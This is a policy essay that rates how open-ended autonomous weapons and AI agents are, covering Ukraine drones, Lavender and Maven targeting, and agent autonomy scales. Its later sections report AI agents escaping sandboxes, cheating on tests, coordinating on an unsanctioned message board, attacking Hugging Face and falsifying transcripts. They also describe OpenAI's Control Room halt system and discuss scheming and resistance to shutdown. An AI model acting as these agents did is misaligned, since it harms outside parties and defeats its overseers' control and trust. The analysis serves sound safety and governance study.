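The autonomous drones used in Ukraine have operated within fairly tight limits on area and time. The number of attacks has also been limited, since each drone apparently destroys itself when it strikes, although Russia sent its drones at Zaporizhzhia in waves. There is little sign that rules produced these limits. Small batteries, low prices and disposable airframes are enough to explain them, so cheaper or better hardware could loosen them even if nobody decided to.

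The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company whose terminal guidance is in wide use, is already working toward more autonomous drones and described a five-step plan to CSIS. One step is a drone that drops a bomb on its target and flies home. With automatic targeting added, the pilot might only have to launch the drone and pick a point on the map. The drone would no longer be limited to one strike, at least across several flights. Another step would place interceptor drones in front of a trench, where they could wait and launch themselves at incoming drones. They might stay on watch for a very long time, but their target class would be narrow and contain no people, much like that of Phalanx on a ship.

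The search area could also grow. In NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026), Beskrestnov says it is "only a matter of time" before Russia adds this kind of AI to the Shahed, its long-range attack drone. A Shahed can fly for hundreds of kilometres, far beyond what a Molniya's battery allows. If a Shahed searched for its own targets, its fuel would no longer keep the search area small, and the only tight limit on where it attacked would be the one its crew programmed.

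## Can the dimensions be combined into one score, and what do they leave out?

An official deciding whether a Shahed that searches for its own targets needs special approval would find one score easier to use than six ratings. The ratings are easy to combine, but the score depends as much on how they are combined as on the weapon.

Suppose an analyst rates each dimension from 0 to 3. A 0 means people decide the matter completely, as when a pilot picks the target. A 1 means they leave a little to the weapon, a 2 means they leave a lot, and a 3 means no limit they set makes much practical difference. For abort, a 0 means somebody can reliably stop the attack and a 3 means nobody can. The table shows these ratings for a magnetic sea mine and the original Harpy, along with three ways of combining them.

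| | Magnetic sea mine | Harpy |
|---|---|---|
| Target selection | 3 | 3 |
| Target class breadth | 3 | 1 |
| Geographic box | 0 | 2 |
| Loiter time | 3 | 2 |
| Abort | 3 | 3 |
| Retasking | 0 | 0 |
| **Average of all six** | **2.0** | **1.8** |
| **Most open dimension alone** | **3** | **3** |
| **Area × time × class breadth** | **0** | **4** |

The mine is more open-ended if the ratings are averaged, the Harpy is more open-ended if they are multiplied, and the two weapons tie if each is scored by its most open dimension. The ratings are also judgments. An analyst who gave the mine a 2 for target class, because a small wooden boat won't set it off, would get a tie on the average too.

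### What each method gets wrong

An average lets a tight limit on one dimension make up for a loose one on another. Designers do make such trades, as they did with the Harpy, but an average treats every trade as equally good. The mine's average is lower because it can't take on a new task, but that doesn't make the mine any less dangerous to a tanker passing over it.

Scoring a weapon only by its most open dimension assumes that it is no safer than its weakest limit. Some bans work this way, such as the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, which forbids any mine designed for a person to set off, however small the minefield. But this method is too crude as a general measure. The homing missile from the opening example gets a 3 because nobody can abort its attack, so it ties with the mine, although its crew chose the ship and the flight lasts a few minutes.

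The product comes closest to measuring risk because, in the earlier worked example, doubling the ground searched or the number of look-alikes would double the false matches. But the 0 to 3 ratings are only ranks, so an area rated 2 might be a hundred times larger than one rated 1. A single 0 also makes the whole product 0, even for a mine that lies in a shipping lane for years. If the analyst numbered the same four grades from 1 to 4, the mine would score 4 × 1 × 4 = 16 and the Harpy 2 × 3 × 3 = 18, which is nearly a tie. The product also leaves out target selection and abort, so giving the Harpy an operator who could refuse each attack wouldn't change its score.

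Planners could replace the ranks with measurements in square kilometres, hours and look-alikes per square kilometre. That might work for one planned mission, but it can't work for approving a type of weapon, because nobody knows in advance how many lorries will be on the roads where a future crew uses it.

### Why regulators still need a threshold

Six separate ratings show what a designer would have to change. The mine needs a timer or a more selective trigger, while the Harpy needs a smaller search area or a radio link. A designer couldn't identify these changes from an average of 2.0 or 1.8.

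Even so, an official has to approve or refuse a weapon, and a manufacturer needs to know beforehand whether its drone will face a senior review. Existing rules use conditions instead of a combined score. The American directive, for example, exempts weapons that meet certain conditions from senior review.

The Convention on Cluster Munitions, which the ICRC offers as a model, also sets conditions, and a weapon must meet all of them to escape the ban. It must carry fewer than ten explosive submunitions, and each must be designed to detect and attack a single object and have electronic features that destroy or deactivate the submunition. The American sensor fuzed weapon carries 40 munitions, so it would fail the first condition however accurate each one was.

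The ICRC wants states to limit autonomous weapons "through a combination" of measures. The only substitution it describes is a self-destruct or self-neutralisation mechanism in place of human supervision. Under that rule, a Harpy that destroys itself when it finds no target might be acceptable, but an ordinary sea mine would not. This seems better than any of the three formulas for combining dimensions because it specifies which limit can replace which.

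Any threshold gives designers a reason to build systems that fall just below it. If a rule limits each drone to ten minutes and a small area, an army can comply and still cover a larger area for longer by launching more drones.

### A hundred drones launched together

In the worked example, a ten-minute search of the sparse area had about a 14 per cent chance of ending in a wrong strike, which a commander might accept. If the commander sends a hundred such drones to a hundred separate boxes, the expected result is 14 wrong strikes and 13 correct ones. Together the drones search about 1,670 square kilometres in the time one drone searches 17, yet each has the same six ratings as a drone sent alone.

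Rating the whole launch instead of each drone captures part of this, because the combined search box is a hundred times larger. But it misses the problem if all hundred drones search the same 17 square kilometres. The area and time are then the same as for one drone, but a hundred cameras pass over each of the 17 or so look-alikes. If every pass carried an independent 1 per cent chance of error, the drones would strike about ten of the 17.

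The ICRC lists scale separately from duration and area, and scale also affects the legal judgment a commander has to make. According to the ICRC, a commander who sends loitering munitions against several radars in one air-defence system may weigh the military advantage of each strike in light of the whole attack. If the strikes are unconnected, the commander must be able to justify each one separately. A commander who sent a hundred drones after unrelated vehicles would have to justify a hundred strikes before launch.

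Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* defines a robotic swarm as robots working collectively towards a goal, so launching many drones is not the same as launching a swarm. A hundred drones that don't coordinate raise only the question of number. Drones in a swarm can also pass targets to each other, which already counts as retasking. The ICRC also worries about emergent behaviour, meaning patterns in the group's actions that nobody programmed. A commander could then predict the swarm's effects only as probabilities, and the ICRC concludes that complex swarms of this kind that rely on machine learning would probably be unlawful in themselves.

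Adding the number of attacks as a seventh dimension would answer most of the objection about scale. People can fix that number before launch, just as they fix a timer, and the number of bombs or drones limits it. The argument for leaving it out is that it measures how much force an army uses, while the six dimensions measure how much people left undecided. If an army fires two thousand missiles, each at a building that an officer has studied, the attack is enormous but software selects none of the targets. That argument holds wherever a person selects each target. Where software selects them, every additional strike is another choice that people have handed over, so the profile of those weapons should include the number of attacks.

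### When a classifier behaves unexpectedly

The ratings treat a weapon's limits as a description of what it will do. That is reasonable for a magnetic trigger but less so for an image classifier that learned from examples. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, accepts that there is a serious case for military autonomy but warns that such models' "behavior under conditions outside their training distribution is not reliably predictable".

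In early tests, Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI platform for handling targets, identified tanks correctly 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). In snow its accuracy fell to 30 per cent, yet snow changes none of the six ratings, since the target class, the area and the time limit all stay the same.

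Those tests are old, and the figures don't separate missed tanks from other objects mistaken for tanks. If the snow only made the software miss more tanks, a weapon that used it would be less useful but no more dangerous to civilians. This objection depends on how often the software would have mistaken a bus for a tank, which can't be determined from the published figures.

Testing reduces the uncertainty slowly. Suppose a classifier makes no mistakes on 300 pictures of civilian vehicles. If its true error rate were 1 per cent, it would still classify all 300 correctly about one time in twenty (0.99 to the power of 300 is 0.049), so its makers can be about 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 per cent. In a town with 2,000 civilian vehicles, an error rate of 1 per cent would still mean about 20 misclassified vehicles. The test result also holds only for conditions like those in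 the pictures.

Two bills in the US Senate would tighten such testing. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would require the Pentagon to show that AI systems used to apply force make no more errors than trained human operators. The early version of Maven would have failed that test on tanks, even without snow. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require tests in realistic surroundings with civilians present, which would come closer to measuring the right error.

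Predictability would make a poor seventh dimension because it measures how far to trust the limits people set on a task, and is not itself one of those limits. Snow can make the target class rating unreliable, and a false satellite signal can do the same to the area rating. Noting the evidence beside each rating would be more useful. For example, a class breadth rating of 1 is much better supported by winter tests than by the maker's claim.

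It also makes sense to judge a weapon's limits separately from its software's reliability. A contact mine is highly predictable but still very open-ended. Tight limits can reduce the harm from a software failure, because a weapon whose classifier fails during ten minutes over an empty desert has little to hit. But the six ratings can't replace the ICRC's proposed ban on weapons whose effects their users cannot predict.

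### When software draws up the target list

A missile that a person aims at a building gets a 0 for target selection and a low rating on almost everything else, whether the coordinates came from a scout who watched the building for a week or from a program that ranked thousands of buildings overnight. In *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality*, Watson (2026) describes traditional lethality as "contained in discrete weapons" and argues that the change AI brings is in decision-making. If that is right, a scheme for classifying weapons overlooks much of what AI has changed.

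The best-known examples come from Gaza. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) explains that Israel's Lavender system recommends people as targets, while its Gospel system looks for buildings, tunnels and other infrastructure. It argues that such software lets people offload the decision about who might live or die. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) attributes to Lavender a 10 per cent margin of error in identification, along with loose definitions of a military target and procedures that let operators defer to the system. In a list of 1,000 names, that margin would mean about 100 people wrongly identified. The invented drone searching its target-rich area also happens to get 10 per cent of its strikes wrong, but it scores 3 for target selection, while a bomb aimed at a house on Lavender's list scores 0.

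The evidence for the target lists is stronger than the evidence for the error rate. A UN special rapporteur, quoted in *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (2026), wrote in June 2025 that Israel had developed Lavender, Gospel and a third system to "generate lists of targets". Much of the detail about how operators treated the lists comes from press reports, and outsiders can't test the software.

The war in Iran provides better figures on speed. American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 within about a week, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Just Security reports that the first day's total was ten times what the military could process before it had Maven. In testimony for the Pentagon, Stanley (2026) credited AI with cutting the time needed to synchronise targeting in the Middle East from weeks to hours.

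A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but each may have received more attention than that, because many teams work at once and planners had probably studied some of the targets long before the war. Still, the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson reports, in findings summarised by GZERO Media (2026), that Maven's capacity rose from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 after the military added language models, and that the ability to cross-check them is eroding. Ten minutes of human checking for each of 5,000 targets would take 833 hours a day, or about 104 people working eight-hour shifts. An army could provide that many, but it could also run the software at that speed without them.

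The strike on the school in Minab is weaker evidence against AI than some coverage suggests. Nobody has publicly attributed it to an AI error, and according to the latest reporting cited by Just Security, commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence.

American doctrine may soon give software more of the early steps in targeting. Under the existing rules, a human operator starts each action. The version approved in April 2026 would have AI start some steps under a person's supervision, according to Amoussou. The Pentagon hasn't published it, and an official told Bloomberg that the department's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously. That can be true of every weapon even if software determines which buildings an officer considers.

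Witnesses made a similar point at a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026, warning that AI shortens the time in which people can intervene. Oliverio reports that critics' concern extends beyond weapons that select their own targets. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, apparently announced this hearing in its notice *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. The commission's record includes a report on the Zaporizhzhia drone and an investigation of Lavender. In the first case software steered a weapon to its target with nobody watching, and in the second people ordered the strikes.

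### Should the scheme cover the list as well?

The existing dimensions can handle part of this objection. An officer who approves a name from Lavender with nothing else to go on hasn't really chosen the target, so the strike should get a high rating for target selection. You can't determine that rating by inspecting the bomb, but the same is already true of the geographic box.

The remaining case is the officer who checks each target but sees only those the software proposed. A seventh dimension could record where the proposal came from, with a 0 for a target that people found and a 3 for one taken unchecked from a list. This would make the ratings less misleading, but it would greatly widen what they cover. The same list can supply aircraft, artillery and infantry, so a raid by soldiers with rifles could be rated as partly open-ended. *Beyond Targeting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown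 University, notes that such decision-support tools can also help with almost any military process that involves large amounts of data.

The stronger reason for rating only the weapon, and not the target list, is that a bad list needs different remedies. A timer, a small search area and an abort button limit what happens after launch, but they don't correct a wrong name on the list. If the list's rating were averaged with the others, a short flight could appear to make up for a bad list. The ICRC also leaves decision-support software out of its paper on autonomous weapons and deals with it separately.

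Congress may take the same approach. The House version of the 2027 defence bill would require Pentagon guidelines for AI that supports or recommends decisions on the use of force, including software for developing targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. These guidelines could set a maximum error rate for a target list and the number of people needed to check it.

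## How do the scope and ambition of AI agents compare?

People who give a job to an AI agent have to decide how much of it to specify in advance, much as a drone's crew does. A company might ask an agent to correct one error in one file, or to keep its website running and fix whatever breaks. The agent writes code in both cases, but in the second it also has to work out what needs fixing, and the job has no set end.

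An agent's scope is the range of tasks, tools, places and time that people allow it. Its ambition is how large a change in the world its goal requires, and whether that goal has an end point. Scope corresponds fairly well to the six dimensions for weapons, but ambition doesn't correspond to any of them.

Some open-endedness is part of what researchers mean by an agent. In a 2023 OpenAI paper on governing such systems, Shavit and colleagues wrote that agents work towards goals over an extended period "without their behavior having been specified in advance". *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) quotes this among seven influential definitions. A cruise missile on a programmed route would not meet this definition, but a Harpy might, since nobody specifies which radar it will attack.

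### How researchers rate agents

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate agents from 0 to 5 on four dimensions:

- autonomy, or how much the agent does without outside direction;
- efficacy, which combines how much the agent can change in its environment with whether that environment is simulated, physical or reachable only through people;
- goal complexity, from a single aim that the agent pursues directly to many subgoals that it has to balance and put in order;
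- generality, or how many kinds of task the agent can do.

The table gives three of their profiles. The last two rows apply the same definitions to weapons, which they did not rate.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
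| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Harpy | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Magnetic sea mine | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The mine and the Harpy tie, as they do on the loop scale, because none of the four dimensions directly covers how long a system may act or over what area. The Waymo gets a 4 for goal complexity because it has to balance safety, speed and comfort when planning a route, but its job ends at the destination the passenger chooses. Goal complexity mostly measures how hard a goal is to reach, not how much effect reaching it would have. The top grade, "unbounded", covers latitude as well as ability, because it is for an agent that can also generate its own goals and interpret vague instructions.

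Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, use a single scale and name its levels after the user's role. Their example is a request for a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy:

1. Operator: the user plans the research, and the agent suggests searches or summarises a page on request.
2. Collaborator: the user and the agent divide the work, and the user can take over any part of it.
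3. Consultant: the agent leads and asks the user which areas to explore, but the user can't take over directly.
4. Approver: the agent asks only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential.
5. Observer: the agent does everything, and the user can only read its logs or press an emergency off switch.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the five levels, traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea machines. Sharkey's list for weapons comes from the same field. The crew of a Patriot battery are approvers in semi-automatic mode and observers in automatic mode. The Harpy doesn't fit on the five-level scale because even level 5 includes an off switch, which the Harpy lacks.

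The scale also has a gap that doesn't arise with weapons. Feng and colleagues count another AI agent as a possible user, so an agent that takes every instruction from a second agent would be at level 1, the most closely directed level, even if no person had looked at the work for a week.

They acknowledge that the levels don't cover the range of tools an agent can use, which they call agency. An agent that uses only a calculator but runs unsupervised all day has high autonomy and low agency. A Phalanx gun in automatic mode is similar. They propose certificates that would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with particular tools in a particular environment. Adding a tool would invalidate the certificate, much as changing an American weapon's targets can require a new review.

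### What users allow in practice

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's autonomy is a design choice separate from its capability. The link between the two is disputed. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of autonomy scales, describes an earlier scheme by Morris and colleagues in which autonomy increases as AI becomes more capable. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, cites the same scheme as treating autonomy as a separate choice. The readings are compatible if greater capability makes it worth giving an agent more autonomy, but people still decide whether to do so.

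Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long its coding agent, Claude Code, worked before finishing, asking a question or being interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The increase didn't jump when new models came out, which suggests that it came partly from users becoming more willing to let the agent continue.

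Claude Code asks before each action by default, but users can approve everything in advance. New users did so in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic concludes that they had moved from approving each step (in military terms, being in the loop) to watching and stepping in (being on the loop).

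Hawley's work on Patriot is a reason for caution about that conclusion, because people are bad at monitoring a machine that usually works. But programmers, unlike a missile crew, can test code before they use it and can usually undo a mistake. Anthropic also sampled 998,481 actions by agents that outside customers had built and judged only 0.8 per cent to be irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions.

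Human involvement fell from 87 per cent of the simplest actions in that sample to 67 per cent of the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. The data come from one company's customers and are already old. By July 2026 OpenAI was writing about models whose actions may unfold "over hours, days, or even weeks".

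### The six dimensions applied to agents

| Weapon dimension | Counterpart for an AI agent | Bounded example | Open-ended example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target selection | Who sets the goal | "Correct this error" | "Improve whatever needs improving" |
| Target class breadth | Generality | One kind of task | Any work that people do on a computer |
| Geographic box | Permissions and environment | One folder on an isolated computer | The internet, with the company's passwords |
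| Loiter time | Permitted running time | Ten minutes | Until somebody stops it |
| Abort | Interruption | Someone is watching and can stop it at once | Nobody is watching |
| Retasking | Self-made subgoals | The agent asks before departing from an agreed plan | The agent chooses and changes its own steps |

AI agents and weapons are most alike in how their goals are set. A person who asks an agent to correct a particular error has chosen its target, as a missile crew chooses a ship. If the request is to find and fix errors, the person has chosen only a kind of target.

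Weapons and AI agents are less alike in generality, because a weapon's sensors limit what it can do and a language model has no comparable limit. The Harpy can't home in on a lorry, since its receiver detects only radio signals. An agent assigned to do the bookkeeping can usually still write software and send persuasive emails. Only its instructions, training and permissions keep it to bookkeeping.

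An agent's permissions and environment determine which files it can open, which accounts it can use and which other computers it can reach. Developers often run agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to block access to anything outside. A drone can leave its area if its navigation fails or an enemy feeds it false signals, but its software doesn't look for gaps in the boundary, whereas an agent may. OpenAI describes a model that spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox so that it could post code to GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. Earlier models had given up on that part of the job.

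That agent had a modest goal but was very persistent. According to IT Brief New Zealand, OpenAI explained that the persistence that let the model work for long periods also gave it more chances to do things users had not authorised. The company withdrew its staff's access to the model, built new tests from the failures and restored access with restrictions. A longer search gives a drone more chances to make a mistaken strike, whereas a longer run gave this model more time to get past the boundary itself.

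Interrupting an agent is like aborting a weapon's mission, and neither helps if nobody knows that there is something to stop. But an agent can also stop and ask for clarification, which almost no weapon does. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it, though Anthropic warns that it may not be asking at the right moments. Waiting for an answer is also much less of a problem for an agent than for a drone in flight.

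AI agents constantly set themselves new subgoals, which is the counterpart of a weapon's software retasking the weapon. For example, an agent correcting an error may find that a test program won't run and decide to repair that program first. Most of these detours are harmless, and the ability to take them is why people use agents. Unlike the Golden Horde bombs, which could only switch between plays their planners had approved, an agent writes its own plays.

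### Running time and time horizon

The best-known number for agents is the "time horizon" that METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes for each model. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing, where length means how long the task takes a human expert. Although it is expressed as a time, like a loiter time, it measures difficulty. A model with a five-hour horizon might finish a five-hour task in 20 minutes, and its user might permit it to run for ten minutes or ten days.

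Anthropic compares METR's horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, nearly five hours, with how long Claude Code works at a stretch. Only about one in a thousand stretches lasted longer than about 42 minutes. The comparison can't show exactly how much ability went unused, because METR's figure counts human working time and the Claude Code figure counts elapsed time. Anthropic still concludes that users gave the models less freedom than the models could handle, which seems right given how short most stretches were.

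*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's November 2026 update found that the leading models can finish tasks that take an expert about a working week. This time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth in a year. Models did worse where the work called for judgment and had no checkable answer. METR (2026) cautioned in January that its test tasks are self-contained, whereas most human projects lasting months need collaboration, so a three-year horizon would not show that a model could do a three-year job unaided.

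A time limit restricts a drone more reliably than an AI agent. The drone in the earlier worked example searches 100 square kilometres in an hour, and a better image classifier would not make it fly faster. An AI agent can do more in an hour each time its developer improves the model, so a one-hour limit becomes looser every few months.

### What a fuel tank does that a rule doesn't

A drone's fuel and single warhead limit what it can do, regardless of its software. A faulty classifier can make the drone strike the wrong vehicle, but not a second one.

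An agent has few limits of this kind. If it has access to a cloud computing account, it may be able to start more copies of itself. A hundred copies running for an hour do a hundred hours of work, so limiting each copy's time barely restrains the group. If an agent can spend money, it can buy what it lacks. It can also save its notes in a file so that another agent can continue after it stops. Sending a hundred drones together raises a similar problem, but somebody has to build and launch each drone.

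Agents can also choose their means, which is probably the largest difference. A loitering munition can achieve its goal only by diving on a target. The crew may not know which lorry it will hit, but they know it will either hit something or miss. If a manager asks an agent to get a supplier to deliver sooner, the agent might send a polite email, offer more money, invent a competing offer or threaten a lawsuit. The agent would count as bounded on target selection because the manager chose the supplier, but the manager has left it to choose the method, which matters more in this case.

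A seventh row for the choice of means would help with agents but add little for most weapons. People can limit an agent's means with a list of approved actions, as the Air Force did for its bombs. Such a list gets harder to write as tasks become more general. For example, an entry for "send email" would allow both a polite request and an invented offer.

### How much a goal asks for

The size of an agent's goal is a separate matter. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a philosopher's book about AI far more capable than people, distinguishes two kinds of system. A "genie" carries out one command and then waits for the next, while a "sovereign" has a standing mandate to pursue broad and possibly very long-range aims. A homing missile resembles a genie, except that it carries out only one command. No weapon resembles a sovereign, but a naval mine's order to explode under passing ships,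 like a sovereign's mandate, never expires.

The mine shows that ambition has two parts, which can vary separately:

| | The goal has a finish | The goal has no finish |
|---|---|---|
| Small change | A missile fired at one ship; an agent correcting one error | A sea mine; an agent that sorts incoming email |
| Large change | An agent told to develop a vaccine for a new disease | An agent told to keep increasing a company's profits |

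Every weapon discussed so far belongs in the top row. This placement reflects the software's goal, not the harm the weapon can do. A single missile can kill hundreds of people and change the course of a war, but its software's goal is only to sink the ship.

How open-ended an agent is therefore doesn't determine how ambitious its goal is. A drone that selects its own targets has a tiny goal, to hit one matching object, while an agent told to increase a company's profits has a vast one, even if a manager approves each step. That supervision helps, but each step may look reasonable while the whole plan leads to an outcome the manager would never have approved. OpenAI similarly says of its own models that checking single actions is no longer enough to track the intent behind a long series of them.

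Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest researchers on AI alignment, proposed keeping an advanced AI to limited tasks. He defines a task as a goal that an AI can fully satisfy by affecting a limited part of the world, for a limited time and with limited effort. The limits on place and time are close to a weapon's geographic box and loiter time, so his "task" is nearly the same as a mission-bounded weapon's mission. The limit on effort corresponds to the single warhead, which is built into the weapon's hardware.

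A modest goal can call for unlimited effort. In a 2016 talk, Yudkowsky used the example of a machine that has to fill a cauldron with water. The goal is small and has an obvious finish, but if the machine tries to make it as likely as possible that the cauldron is full, there is always more it could do. One trip with the bucket might make this 99 per cent likely, and a second check 99.9 per cent. The machine could then guard the cauldron or prevent anyone from switching the machine off.

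AI agents' goals can also differ in how far ahead they reach, a difference with no military parallel. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether an AI's goals concern only results within a training episode, meaning the stretch of activity for which training rewards or penalises it, or reach beyond it. An AI whose goals reach further could have a reason to behave well during training, so that people deploy it and it can pursue those goals later. How far ahead a goal reaches does not depend on how long the system runs. An agent could draft a plan for the next thirty years in ten minutes, while a mine that may be active for decades responds only to the ship above it now.

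### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing left their assigned environment and attacked another company. After six days at OpenAI's offices, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt reconstructed much of the incident for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated from each other. Mistakes in the test made some tasks impossible. From 8 July, agents that mostly had such tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and in doing so found signs of other agents. About 1,200 of them ended up exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. On 11 July, about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They recognised in their written reasoning that this was outside the scope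 of their tasks. They appeared to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked.

| Counterpart dimension | What OpenAI had set | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Solve one assigned hacking task | Agents sought a passing score by tampering with the test |
| Generality | Hacking tasks | Agents also organised and assigned work to each other |
| Environment | Separate, isolated sandboxes | A shared message board, then another company's systems |
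| Running time | A computing budget for each agent | Work outlasted the agent that began it |
| Interruption | OpenAI could end any run | OpenAI didn't know that the attack was under way |
| Subgoals | Use one specified weakness in a program | Hundreds of agents pursued joint projects that they had devised |

These agents were bounded on paper on every dimension in the table, but several of the boundaries failed together, and each failure made another easier. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the agent which created the message board was running short of computing budget and handed its accumulated work to a successor with more. The successor then became a main organiser of the other agents. A drone low on fuel cannot hand over its work in this way.

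As far as the published findings show, none of the agents pursued anything grander than a passing score on a test, so they belong in the same cell as the missile in the table of goals above. As in Yudkowsky's cauldron example, nothing in the goal limited how much effort to spend on it. An impossible task made this worse because the agents could never finish legitimately. They kept looking for another way, whereas a loitering munition that finds no target eventually runs out of fuel.

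A low-ambition agent can therefore do things its developers never foresaw. But ambition still matters, because agents with a large and lasting goal would have had reasons to continue after the test, whereas most of the activity in this incident died down by 13 July as runs ended.

These agents also shouldn't be treated as typical. They were assigned to break into software, so they had been told to practise the skill they misused, and one of the models was an internal one that OpenAI calls highly persistent. The investigators read about 1,300 transcripts with help from AI agents that they call often unreliable. OpenAI could remove unpublished information from the report, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions without their noting it. They also found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, whereas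 the Patriot's operators could assume that the missile wasn't altering their displays.

### Stopping a job within 35 seconds

OpenAI could have ended the attack by ending the runs, but Fortune (2026) reports that the company didn't know its agents were hacking Hugging Face. Two months later, it noticed a problem but was still slow to stop it. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes how, on 20 September, an agent in training found a gap in its sandbox and began sending questions to an outside chatbot. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

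In November OpenAI described a system meant to prevent such delays. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that it tracks every job in the company's research that uses a model, and that it halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the steps:

1. Monitoring models check the reasoning and actions of the model that is running.
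2. If they find a problem, they raise an alert or pause the job themselves, depending on the risk.
3. To end a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
4. When the job next asks for model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses.

The last two steps should take at most 35 seconds. The delay comes from stored copies of the permissions, which take time to update, and OpenAI wants to bring it close to zero.

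On 20 September, a halt within 35 seconds of the staff member's acknowledgement would have ended the run less than 16 minutes after the first question, rather than about 162 minutes after it. Nearly all of those 16 minutes would have been spent detecting the problem and responding to the alert. The 35 seconds covers only the time after a decision to halt. In July no one made that decision, so Control Room would have helped only if its monitors had caught what OpenAI's staff missed.

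Whether stopping agents in 35 seconds is fast depends on what they can do in that time. If 700 agents each took one action every ten seconds, they would take about 2,450 more actions before they stopped. In a coding job those actions would mostly be wasted effort, but in an attack on a bank they could be the ones that matter. Ending a drone's flight removes the drone, but halting an AI agent stops only the model. An ordinary program that the agent has already started on someone else's computer may keep running.

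Control Room has a better default than many weapons. If it breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers, whereas a drone set to "carry on" continues its mission when jammed. Refusing is more practical for a company than for an army facing jammers, since a false alarm wastes only some computing time. An agent that attacked Control Room would halt itself and all the other research jobs the system covers.

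The system covers OpenAI's research, not the models its customers use, for which 凤凰网 says OpenAI has separate arrangements. Stan explains that a widely used model is harder to stop because it may run in data centres around the world, some outside its developer's control, and engineers build these so that no single failure stops the service. Politicians have proposed making such a switch compulsory. A bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would let the US homeland security secretary order a dangerous system to slow down or shut down. One from Senator John Kennedy would leave the switch with the companies, but neither bill would help with a problem that nobody had noticed.

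### Does experience with weapons carry over?

There is a good case that studying weapons teaches us little about open-ended agents. The limits that people set on weapons mostly guard against mistaking one object for another. In July the danger came from the means the agents chose, not from mistakes about what they were attacking, and weapons have almost no choice of means. Weapons also have physical limits that agents lack, and no weapon in service has large goals. On this view, someone who learned about autonomy from the Harpy would expect an agent to fail by attacking the wrong target, and would look for the wrong signs.

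The opposing view is that the useful evidence is about people, not machines. In Ukraine, jamming pushed both armies to let software finish attacks, and Russia apparently went on to use the drone with no operator that struck Zaporizhzhia. Neither army had to decide in principle that machines should choose targets, because each step solved a practical problem and the other side was doing the same.

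There are signs that competition puts similar pressure on AI companies. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model that it judged to pose a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Its limit would then depend on what competitors do, although a statement about what a company would consider is weaker evidence than a release. OpenAI has also tightened its safeguards. After the September incident it paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models for a fortnight, which armies at war can rarely do. By November, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), it was training models without an internet connection and stopping any job that reached the internet.

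Limits can also loosen without competition. Claude Code's users stopped approving each action because they had got used to the agent and approval takes time. If an agent takes 500 steps and a person spends ten seconds on each, checking them takes 83 minutes. The reviewer's time is the limiting factor here, as the radio link is in Ukraine. This kind of loosening is better documented than loosening through competition, but the evidence comes from programming, where mistakes do little harm.

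The battlefield record is therefore a reasonable guide to which limits people will give up, namely those that slow them down or make them less likely to succeed, but a poor guide to what an agent will do with the added freedom. In Ukraine, small batteries kept some limits on drones tight regardless of what people chose. The closest equivalent for an AI agent would be a cap on total computing that all its copies share and none can raise.
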